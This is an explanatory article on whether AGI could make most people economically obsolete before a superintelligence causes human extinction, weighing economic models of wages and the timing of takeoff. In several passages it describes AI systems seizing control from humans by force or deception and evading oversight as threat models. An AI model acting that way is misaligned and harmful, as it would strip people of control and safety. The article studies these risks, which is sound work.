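# Whether AGI could make people economically obsolete before superintelligence causes human extinction

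## What the argument claims

Economists and labour ministries study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass loss of work. A smaller, mostly separate group of AI researchers and philosophers studies how it could cause human extinction, usually by asking how a machine far cleverer than humans might escape their control. A few writers connect the two harms. They expect AI to take away most people's economic value first, and they expect this loss to make extinction possible, either because nobody with power will have a reason to keep people fed or because a weakened society will be unable to stop hostile AI systems.

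Jess Whittlestone gives a short version of the argument in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, in which AI systems come to do most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people. Earlier machines moved people from one kind of work to another, but this time the economy needs less human work of any kind. As people play a smaller part in the economy, they lose influence over it, while AI systems control more of its resources and make more of its decisions. Eventually the economy is so geared towards AI activity that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains that keep humans alive. Whittlestone takes these steps from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, and grants that they depend on debatable assumptions: that AI becomes this capable, that firms automate most valuable work in practice, and that people fail to keep high-level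 control over the AI systems in the economy.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. Journalists often conflate the two. For example, the Fortune article *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) described AGI as technology that "matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities", which would also cover superintelligence. The distinction matters here because the argument about obsolescence concerns a period when AGI exists and superintelligence does not. That period could be short, because AI that matches human researchers could take over the work of building better AI, an idea that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces to the mathematician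 I. J. Good. Writers on the subject call the move from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would be fast or slow.

Economic obsolescence means that most people can no longer earn a living from their work because machines do it more cheaply. AGI could exist without this happening, because it is defined by ability at cognitive work, not by price. An AI system could match an accountant and still cost more to run than the accountant's salary, and a plumber stays employable until robots improve as well.

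Technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by automation, may be a sign of obsolescence but is not the same thing. Many people in a town could lose their jobs to automation and still be able to earn a living after retraining or moving away. People could also become obsolete with hardly any unemployment, if they kept working for wages too low to live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, quotes a line that draws this distinction, describing a future "useless class" whose members would be unemployable, which is worse than unemployed. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, may therefore be a better gauge of obsolescence than the unemployment rate.

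Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or protect themselves. A pensioner with a generous state income but no say over the ministry that pays it is disempowered only in the relative sense. Many people would still call a world like this bad. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects any future in which AI or a small unelected group controls humanity, however comfortable everyone is. But people's basic needs are still met in that comfortable future, so anyone who argues that relative disempowerment leads to extinction has to explain why that would change.

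Human extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is broader and includes any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so it might cover a species that is well fed but has no further say over its own future. In the press, "doom" can mean either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some insiders use the word for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. This makes published probabilities hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, but by "doom" he meant the destruction of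 much of what humanity values, which people could survive. The two figures measure different outcomes over very different periods, so they don't show which researcher thinks extinction is more likely.

### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows. The last step comes in two versions, and either will do.

- (1) AGI makes most human work not worth paying for.
- (2) This happens before a superintelligence can overpower humanity.
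- (3) People whose work has no value lose power, and redistribution does not restore it.
- (4a) People without power lose the means to survive.
- (4b) Weakened societies cannot prevent a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans by force, deception or both.

Premise 1 is a claim about wages and costs. It includes the word "most", so it could still be true if footballers, priests and a few politicians kept their jobs.

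Premise 2 concerns whether obsolescence comes before a superintelligence *can* overpower humanity, which may be long before anybody dies. Suppose a superintelligence gains that ability in 2032, most people lose their livelihoods in 2034, and humanity dies out in 2040. Obsolescence would have come six years before extinction but two years after the point of no return, after which humans can no longer change the outcome. Losing their jobs would have made no difference to whether people survived. A forecast that jobs will disappear before extinction can therefore be correct without supporting premise 2.

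Premise 3 includes the political claim that people have power partly because others need their work. In *The Slow Way*, a journalist's account of the argument, Leighton Woodhouse observes that even lords and slave owners had to leave their labourers enough to live on, since production depended on them. If machines do the producing, owners no longer have that reason to leave people enough to live on. The premise also includes a claim about the obvious remedy, which is to tax the owners of the machines and pay everybody an income. Whittlestone replies that a universal basic income would get money to people without jobs but leaves open how they would have power.

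Barak takes nearly the opposite view. He argues in the Windows on Theory essay that a "permanent underclass" is untenable as long as democracy lasts, because a government whose voters are mostly in economic pain will have to find a way to help them. The disagreement is over whether people's votes still give them power once their work no longer does. Barak does not take this for granted, and the same essay discusses at length how AI could erode the checks that keep a democracy from sliding into authoritarian rule.

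Many versions of the story stop before they reach premise 4a. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk as chains of cause and effect, includes seven chains from six speakers in which AI reaches human level, people no longer contribute anything necessary, and AI takes over the dominant role on Earth. Humans finish those chains "marginalized or obsolete". But marginalized people can go on living for a very long time, and premise 4a requires that they lose food, land, energy or safety. Premise 4b requires instead that the effects of losing work leave a society unable to stop a takeover it could once have stopped.

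The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of premise 1, times that of premise 2 given premise 1, times that of premise 3 given both, times the probability that at least one version of the last step holds given the first three premises. A person can therefore think every step more likely than not and still think the whole sequence unlikely. For illustration, someone who put each of these four probabilities at 70% should put the sequence at about 24%.

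### Three readings of "obsolescence first"

People who say that obsolescence comes before extinction may mean any of three things, and they need different premises for each.

| Reading | What it asserts | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Obsolescence happens earlier than extinction, and may have nothing to do with it | 1, plus the bare order of dates; not 2 |
| Enabling | Obsolescence makes a later takeover more likely | 1, 2, 3 and 4b |
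| Direct | Obsolescence itself leads to extinction | 1, 3 and 4a |

The temporal reading is the easiest to defend and has the fewest implications. It can be true even if premise 2 is false, as in the example above, where people lose their livelihoods before humanity goes extinct but after a superintelligence has gained the means to overpower them. Someone who expects office work to disappear in 2031 and a rogue superintelligence to kill everyone in 2036 fully accepts this reading, but may think the job losses play no part in causing the extinction. The case for expecting extinction then needs separate support, and mass unemployment is at most a warning sign. Paying the unemployed would be humane, but it wouldn't make anyone safer from the superintelligence.

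On the enabling reading, keeping people economically valuable would make them safer, because an AI takeover is more likely to succeed if most people have lost their economic value. This can be true even if takeover is unlikely in both cases. It is false if a superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat any society, healthy or weak, because the state of society would then make no difference. The reading therefore assumes a middle range of AI systems, dangerous enough to threaten a weakened civilisation but not so strong that a healthy one could do nothing about them. It also assumes that the weakening comes before the takeover attempt.

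The direct reading depends on the timing in premise 2 only because a takeover must not interrupt the economic process that leads to extinction. It does not otherwise require a superintelligence, and no one machine has to outwit humanity or plan its extinction. Each firm replaces its staff with AGI because AGI is cheaper, and AI systems come to buy goods as well as produce them. Woodhouse says demand then moves toward computer chips, data centres and robot factories, and away from the things humans want. People with nothing to sell have to compete for land, energy and food against far richer buyers, and they lose. Woodhouse compares this outcome to the way humans have wiped out many species through indifference. His last step does include a superintelligence with the means and incentive to deny people resources, but a large population of AGI systems serving competing firms and states could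 have the same effect on prices.

The argument also does not require the machines to disobey. Most plans for preventing a takeover consist of work on the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to follow the goals of the people who operate them. Duvenaud argued in the interview with Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even after solving it. If that is right, the direct reading describes a danger that would remain even if much present-day safety research succeeded, which is a large part of why defenders of that reading think the danger is neglected. Other writers doubt that the two dangers are separate in this way. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, treats them as usually a single issue.

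### The pairing in public debate

In politics, the two harms were first discussed together because of a misunderstanding. At a United States Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 (rush transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added. Whittlestone recalls that people all over Twitter mocked the remark, quite reasonably, since Altman had meant the death of everyone. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the best-known public warning of that year, ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and did not mention work.

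On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose backers included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Jobs and extinction appear only in the preamble, where the Institute lists concerns that start with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", continue with losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and end with "national security risks and even potential human extinction".

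The list runs roughly from less terrible harms to more terrible ones, and is not a timeline from obsolescence to extinction. The word "even" marks extinction as the gravest item, and the Institute kept it in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Someone who expects mass unemployment but no extinction can sign the statement in good faith, and so can someone who expects a takeover while everyone still has a job. The preamble also presents all these harms as worries about the race to build superintelligence. On a strict reading, that makes obsolescence a possible result of superintelligence, but premise 2 requires obsolescence to come earlier.

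Newspapers and websites gave extinction far more coverage in 2026, especially after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about it. Most of the coverage described sudden routes to extinction. Axios reported that experts worry about two broad paths: people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Neither involves the labour market. A companion Axios article mentioned jobs only as a reason Americans had already soured on AI. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, written for the Associated Press by Ortutay and Chan (2026), covered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI systems that evade oversight. It quoted a security researcher who dismisses such stories as science fiction, as well as Coxon, who admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

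The slow route got less attention. In the New York Times of 30 April, in a passage reprinted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026), Jasmine Sun wrote that Silicon Valley had long warned of rogue AI and had recently become aware of "a more mundane nightmare", in which ordinary people lose their economic leverage as machines take their jobs. Her contrast between slow and sudden is sharp, but the passage describes people losing power rather than dying, so it covers premise 1 and part of premise 3. Raviv's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), written for CBS News in October, starts from the digital assistants that technology companies seem to release almost daily. Its headline suggests that the little-known scenario may be the hardest to stop.

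According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, think talk of an imminent superintelligent takeover distracts from a concentration of economic power already under way. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that today's AI agents are far more capable than reliable, which for now protects people from a sudden takeover. Companies will want to close that gap, and he expects most ways of doing so to involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, a prospect that worries him more than an AI rebellion.

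## Whether AGI would make human work worthless

People have predicted the end of work before and been wrong. Barnett notes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that machines have taken over one kind of task after another for two centuries, yet average wages have risen and high unemployment has not become permanent. Anyone who defends premise 1, that AGI makes most human work not worth paying for, has to explain why AGI would have a different effect.

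### Why earlier machines did not end work

Many of the old predictions assumed that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so every job a machine takes is gone for good. Economists call this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy. When a machine makes cloth cheaper, buyers have money left to spend on other things, which somebody has to produce. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced the old ones.

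The new spending helps workers only if it goes to things that people can do and machines can't. That condition has held so far. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that mechanisation took over much physical labour and computers much standardised data processing, but each left large areas of work that only humans could do. AGI might not leave such areas. If it can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, extra spending creates extra work for machines. Barnett's Epoch AI article defines AGI this broadly, as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and tasks that nobody has invented yet.

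New jobs may also involve less new work than they seem to. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks, and at that scale a new occupation is a set of old tasks in a new order. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides on an output, types a request, reads the answer, judges it and perhaps tries again. People could do all of this long before the job existed. A machine that can already do the small tasks could therefore do the new job as soon as it appears.

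These economists all have in mind machines that do both physical and mental work, so premise 1 depends on robots as well as AGI.

Korinek and Stiglitz model the effect of such machines on wages by writing an economy's output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. The plus sign is the crucial assumption, because it makes a unit of machine labour a perfect replacement for a unit of human labour. Adding machines then lowers wages much as a sudden influx of workers would, because more labour has to share the same buildings and equipment and each worker adds less to output. Owners of capital gain exactly the amount that the existing labour force loses.

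In the longer run, the owners invest. Wages can stay where they were if capital grows in step with the combined labour force of people and machines, and if people can make more of everything production needs. But nobody can make more land. As machine labour multiplies, producers compete for land and other natural resources, and Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that real wages fall while the gains go to the owners of those resources. Workers could lose even if their wages did not fall, because land for housing would cost more.

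### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

A popular argument against premise 1 is meant to hold even if machines become better than people at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle the economist David Ricardo used to explain why a country gains from trading even with one that makes every product more efficiently. Smith applies it to trade between people and AI.

Suppose a computer running AGI can draft 40 contracts or write 10 lesson plans in a day, while a person can draft 2 contracts or write 1 lesson plan. The computer is better at both. But it could draft 4 contracts in the time it takes to write a lesson plan, while the person could draft only 2 in the time they take to write one, so the person has a comparative advantage in lesson plans. When the person writes a lesson plan the computer would otherwise have written, the computer can draft 4 more contracts,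 which is more than the 2 the person could have drafted that day. As long as computer time is scarce and has other good uses, employing the person adds to total output, however much better the computer gets.

None of this determines how much the person earns. If the computer costs 20 dollars a day to rent and writes a lesson plan in a tenth of a day, each plan costs 2 dollars, and no employer will pay a person more than that for a day spent writing one. If food and shelter cost 5 dollars a day, the person has a comparative advantage, adds to output and can find a job, but can't live on the wage and needs somebody else to supply the other 3 dollars.

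If AI companies find enough valuable uses for their computers, the rent might rise from 20 dollars a day to 100 dollars, and a person could then earn up to 10 dollars for a lesson plan. Smith presents well-paid work as possible, not certain. In this example, wages depend on computing staying scarce enough to keep the rent high.

Several replies to the optimists rely on this gap between having a job and earning a living. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* describes a world where people keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of current wages, which would be consistent with the theory but still bad. *I Don't See How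 Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct answer to Smith, objects that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the situation it was designed for. One relevant assumption is that the number of producers is fixed. This holds for countries such as Portugal trading wine, but a company that wants more machine labour can build another data centre.

But if people could support themselves by trading with one another before AGI existed, why couldn't those on 2 dollars a day go back to doing so?

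### Wages tied to the price of computing

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) takes up this question in *We Won't be Missed*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. He mainly assumes that each kind of valuable work can be done with a finite amount of computing, including robots and energy where the work is physical, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets that pay workers and computers what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

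He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless the supply of bottleneck work grows too or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, which Restrepo called accessory work in a July 2025 draft, can stay fixed in quantity, at a modest price, while the rest of the economy grows. Candidates include arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

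Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. The supply of human labour is fixed and computing keeps growing, so if any bottleneck were left to people alone, the economy would soon have too little of that work and too much of everything else. Firms would then gain by moving computers into it. Humans would therefore not keep a few bottleneck jobs as their speciality, though Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that they would.

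Once this has happened, in the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is A × (Q + human labour measured in computing). Q is the economy's stock of computing and A is what a unit of computing adds to output. Restrepo measures a worker's skill by the computing needed to replicate the work they can do that is hardest to replicate. The wage is A times this skill. In the lesson-plan example, the skill is a tenth of a computer-day and A is 20 dollars, so the wage is 2 dollars. People who do supplementary work that is not automated earn less than the cost of the computing needed to replicate their work, because otherwise replacing them would save money.

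The labour share then shrinks towards zero, because computing power keeps growing while human labour doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could reach 10^54 in the very long run. The second figure is speculative, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At the higher estimate, ten billion brains perform 10^28 operations a second, so computers running at 10^30 would reduce the labour share to about 1%.

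Restrepo is much more optimistic about the level of wages. He argues that AGI changes the value of human skills without making them obsolete, and he proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were in an economy without it. A small, representative group of workers could produce what they used to if they moved into a zone with no AGI. If they were worth more there than outside, the economy could raise output by moving them. But a competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so they must be worth at least as much outside.

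Restrepo also uses this argument to resolve the puzzle about 2 dollars a day, since people who could earn more by trading with one another would do so unless something stopped them. He says the need for another finite resource, such as land, might stop them, because the no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it and the proof would fail. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. The result is also about total wages, so some people's pay could collapse while others' rises.

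The prediction that labour's share of income would fall to near zero is therefore well supported, provided that machines can do everything and computing keeps growing. Predicting that wages would fall too low to live on requires a further assumption, most plausibly that land, energy or food would become too expensive for people who have only their labour to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz think this could happen if AI systems operated for their own benefit and people could not assert ownership over them, even though trade with the systems would at first make humanity richer.

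### Wages that rise and then collapse

Restrepo's results mostly concern an endpoint. Korinek and Suh study the transition to it and find that wages could be a misleading signal for years.

In one economic model, each task has a level of complexity, and machines can do every task below a level that rises over time. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later, so if the capital stock stays the same, wages rise and then fall as automation advances.

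People lose their scarcity value when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in comparable units. If the two are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91%. In a simulation of the second case, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. The earlier rise would give people little reason to expect the fall.

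More capital postpones the collapse, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Spread of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never finish | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
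| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over a large fraction of tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. If some tasks always remain out of reach, the outcome depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that humans still do. With the illustrative values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages eventually collapse if machines take over more than 18% of those tasks a year, because investment can't keep up. At slower rates, wages can grow forever. The 18% threshold is not a forecast, but it shows that wages can collapse even if machines never do everything.

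After wages collapse in the simulation, a worker earns the same as an equivalent unit of capital. Under the same parameter values, this is nearly two-thirds less than the starting wage. Such a cut would ruin many households in rich countries, though average pay there would still be far above the cost of bare survival. In a poor country, average pay might end up close to or below that cost.

The fall is consistent with Restrepo's proof that total wages don't drop, because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. Korinek and Suh start from one where workers already earn more because they work alongside plenty of machines that can't do their jobs. When machines can do those jobs, the extra pay disappears, and in their model the wage returns to what it would be with no automation.

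Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs a fixed resource such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and human labor loses its scarcity value after 25. If machines also take over research, faster technological progress can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but don't model them together, so their paper doesn't show which would be stronger. They also warn that average wages can be misleading, because a shrinking group of workers with skills machines lack could earn more and more while most people's pay collapses.

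### What might keep human work valuable

People may still want some services from other people, however good machines become. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, opens with the "relational sector" as a candidate for what stays scarce. Restrepo argues, however, that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never tired, and whether parents would refuse a sick child superhuman medical care because it lacked that touch. His argument is more convincing for these cases, where patients want above all to get better, than for sport or friendship, where the human being is part of what people want. Korinek and Suh suggest that people might eventually be unable to tell a robot priest from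 a human one, but a football fan who knows that the players are robots may lose interest.

Even if people keep wanting human company, providing it could pay well or badly. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Korinek says that about two-thirds of output now goes to labour. In an economy with an output of 100, that means wages of about 67. If AGI multiplied output by ten and buyers spent 10% of the new total on human labour, workers would share 100 and average pay would rise by about half. If buyers spent 1%, workers would share 10 and average pay would fall by about 85%. Restrepo classifies hospitality and live performance as possible supplementary work, in effect guessing that spending on them would not keep pace with growth, and he says that the boundary depends on future preferences. The preferences of the people who own the machines would increasingly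 be the ones that count, because they would have most of the money.

Governments could add to this demand. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that public policy largely determines what society pays for education, health care and other public services, so a government that valued human teachers and carers could hire more of them at good wages. This would require tax revenue, and the jobs would depend on political decisions rather than market demand.

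Robots may also arrive much later than AGI. Korinek tells Clearer Thinking that purely cognitive work makes up only 10–20% of the economy, and that everything else involves at least some physical interaction. This is a strong reason to doubt that AGI would make most people obsolete at once, but a weaker reason to think they would stay valuable, because displaced office workers would compete for physical jobs and push down pay there. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages could collapse for several years while people still did many tasks. A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that factories already make 90 million cars a year, and expects that even 100 million humanoid robots a year would shock demand for human labour.

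Computing is scarce too. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, which by his figures for the brain would match at most 100,000 people. The comparison is crude, since an AI system might need far fewer operations than a brain to draft a contract, but it suggests that AGI could exist for some time before there were enough chips to replace most workers. Restrepo finds that when computing is the constraint, the change is gradual and total wages grow throughout. When chips are plentiful and firms are waiting only for better software, wages can drop suddenly once it works. Korinek and Suh expect any shortage of chips to be temporary, because high returns attract investment until computing earns no more than other capital. A shortage may delay obsolescence for years, which matters for premise 2, but it does not prevent it.

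Finally, societies could reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep human even though machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If enough work is protected, wages can keep growing after machines become able to do everything. In one simulation of the baseline AGI scenario, a planner lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced. Protection may also be hard to defend once machines do the work better. For example, if AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, defendants would have good reason to object to a law requiring human judges.

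### Wages, jobs and the labour share

Premise 1 is easiest to defend if it is limited to a world where machines become cheap and capable at almost everything, land or energy stays scarce, and neither customers nor governments pay much extra for human work. If any of these conditions fails, people might still earn a living. Parts of the damage could also occur separately, with different consequences for the rest of the argument.

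Falling wages matter most for premise 4a, because people use their wages to buy food and shelter. Whether they can afford these depends on their wages relative to the cost of living. A person whose pay drops from 200 dollars a day to 20 while food and rent stay below 20 is better placed than one whose pay stays at 20 while food and rent rise to 30. Income from property could make up for lost wages, but only for people who own property.

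Falling wages need not cause joblessness, because employers may still want everyone who is willing to work if pay can fall far enough. Korinek and Stiglitz explain why it might not. When a worker's output is worth less than the cost of staying alive, employers can't hire at the market wage, because an employee paid that little could not eat properly and remain productive. Minimum-wage laws could also keep pay above the level at which firms would hire everybody. Public support that covered living costs could keep unemployment low by letting people accept jobs that pay 2 dollars a day. Joblessness is more relevant to premises 3 and 4b, because people without jobs can't strike and may lose faith in institutions that a society would need to resist a takeover.

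The labour share can fall a long way without anyone becoming poorer. In the example where output grows tenfold and workers receive 10% of it, they earn 50% more than before, but the owners of machines and other property receive the other 90%. This would be relative disempowerment. It is directly relevant to premise 3, because a government that raises most of its revenue from data centres has less reason to worry about what its workers want.

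## Which would come first: the arguments about order

Suppose AGI will one day do most work more cheaply than people can. Premise 2 adds that most people will lose their livelihoods before any AI system can overpower humanity. Let L be the first year in which AI could replace most workers, D the number of years employers take to adopt it, and S the first year in which an AI system could take over. Obsolescence comes first only if L + D < S.

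In a hypothetical timeline, labour-replacing AI arrives in 2029 and employers need six years to adopt it, so most people lose their livelihoods in 2035. Premise 2 is then false if takeover-capable AI arrives in 2031, four years earlier, but true if it arrives in 2040, five years later. The direct reading, in which obsolescence itself leads to extinction, needs even more time, because people also have to run out of food or land before a takeover.

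The condition can also be written D < S − L, which means that the adoption delay must be shorter than the time between the arrival of labour-replacing AI and that of takeover-capable AI. Moving both L and S ten years later therefore doesn't change how likely premise 2 is. Slow adoption, which usually helps workers, makes premise 2 less likely. If takeover-capable AI comes first, even instant adoption would be too late.

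Employers also differ in how quickly they can adopt AI. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, while a hospital may need years of trials, contracts and staff retraining. So AI could keep improving quickly while most employers are still adopting an older version.

### Slow takeoff

The best-known argument that the economy would change first comes from a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and has never grown nearly as fast as 19%.

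Christiano's reasoning is largely about money. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one that would already be worth a fortune. If a company could raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier a rival could probably have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected the profits. He also argues that the huge leap from chimpanzees to humans is not a counterexample. Natural selection did not favour apes for being useful, so usefulness could jump when it appeared. AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily.

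History gives him some support. The research group AI Impacts looked for doublings of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so these exceptions are weak evidence that sudden jumps happen.

A smooth improvement in AI could still fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose AI accounts for 0.2 of an output of about 100 and quadruples every year, while the rest stays constant. After four years, total output has risen by only half, to about 151. In the fifth year, it doubles to 305. AI grew at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching total output or employment would have noticed little until near the end.

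Growth can also speed up without making people obsolete. In the early part of Korinek and Suh's simulations, output and wages rise together. Conversely, if AI did clerical work for slightly less than clerks cost, replacing every clerk would put them all out of work but add little to output. Christiano's test could therefore come out as he predicted even if premise 2 is false, especially since the boom he describes might last only a few years, less than the six-year delay in the example above.

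### Ordinary jobs before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett offer better support for premise 2 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), because they discuss jobs directly. They oppose the popular story that AI will first automate research and development (R&D), especially AI research, and that the rest of the economy will follow. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to them, sums up this story as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research.

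They first argue that automating ordinary work would earn more than automating research. By their estimate, R&D spending accounts for about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI companies that want revenue should therefore try to automate office work and other common jobs.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes more kinds of skill than people assume. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others require abilities such as handling tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and directing long studies. An AI system that could do all this could already do many jobs that are more routine.

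AI might still improve its own software repeatedly without help from the wider economy. Erdil and Barnett think such a loop would probably run short of computing power for experiments. Getting more chips would mean automating the semiconductor supply chain, and probably much of the economy that supplies it. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how far the software could improve before computing power ran short. If they are right, the public would notice several waves of job losses before any explosion in technology.

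Even if ordinary work is worth far more in total, it could still come second if companies began with the work that speeds up everything else they do. Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts roughly this. Automation would reach AI researchers gradually, and teachers and novelists more abruptly. For a year or two, public models would perform far below their potential at most work outside AI research, because the best engineers would be busy improving the skills that help with that research.

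The medical scientist is also a poor example, since AI research involves no tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett did have an AI model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that research jobs in general need more than reasoning. But an AI system would not have to do all of this work to become dangerous, and might need to do only the parts that AI researchers do at a computer.

Erdil's latest forecasts are compatible with either order. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. He also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Most people could become obsolete well before automation was complete, so the problem for premise 2 is smaller than the eleven-year gap between those dates would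 suggest. Still, that 20% chance is a large exception to the view that ordinary jobs would go first.

### Scientists before carers

Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, written in the early 2020s, thinks many people underestimate how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting unemployment. They treat mass unemployment as the near-term problem and extinction as a distant one. If AI replaced all three million American truck drivers, he expects they would find other jobs. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to be better than them at essentially everything an employer might pay for.

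Karnofsky lists jobs that would be hard for AI to take over: caring for people who want human company, intricate manual work, interviewing neighbours, producing training data for tasks AI does poorly, and perhaps working on picturesque farms. A machine that left low-skilled workers with no work they could be paid for would need to do everything that, say, 10% of people can do. It might need human-level language, logic, motor control and social skill together.

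AI might be able to do the work of scientists and engineers, and invent new technologies extremely quickly, while still lacking a carer's touch or a farmhand's dexterity. Karnofsky therefore sees a solid chance that such AI would arrive before AI that could do every job, bringing a productivity explosion and perhaps human extinction while everybody still had some skill worth paying for. He suspects that people expect the opposite because they assume the same things will be easy and hard for AI as for humans.

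But his standard for unemployment is stricter than economic obsolescence, because he means workers who have no skills of any economic value. Well before that point, competition from displaced office workers could push pay for care work and farm work below the cost of living. This would make L earlier, perhaps by years, though Karnofsky thinks the remaining human jobs might pay quite well in a much richer economy.

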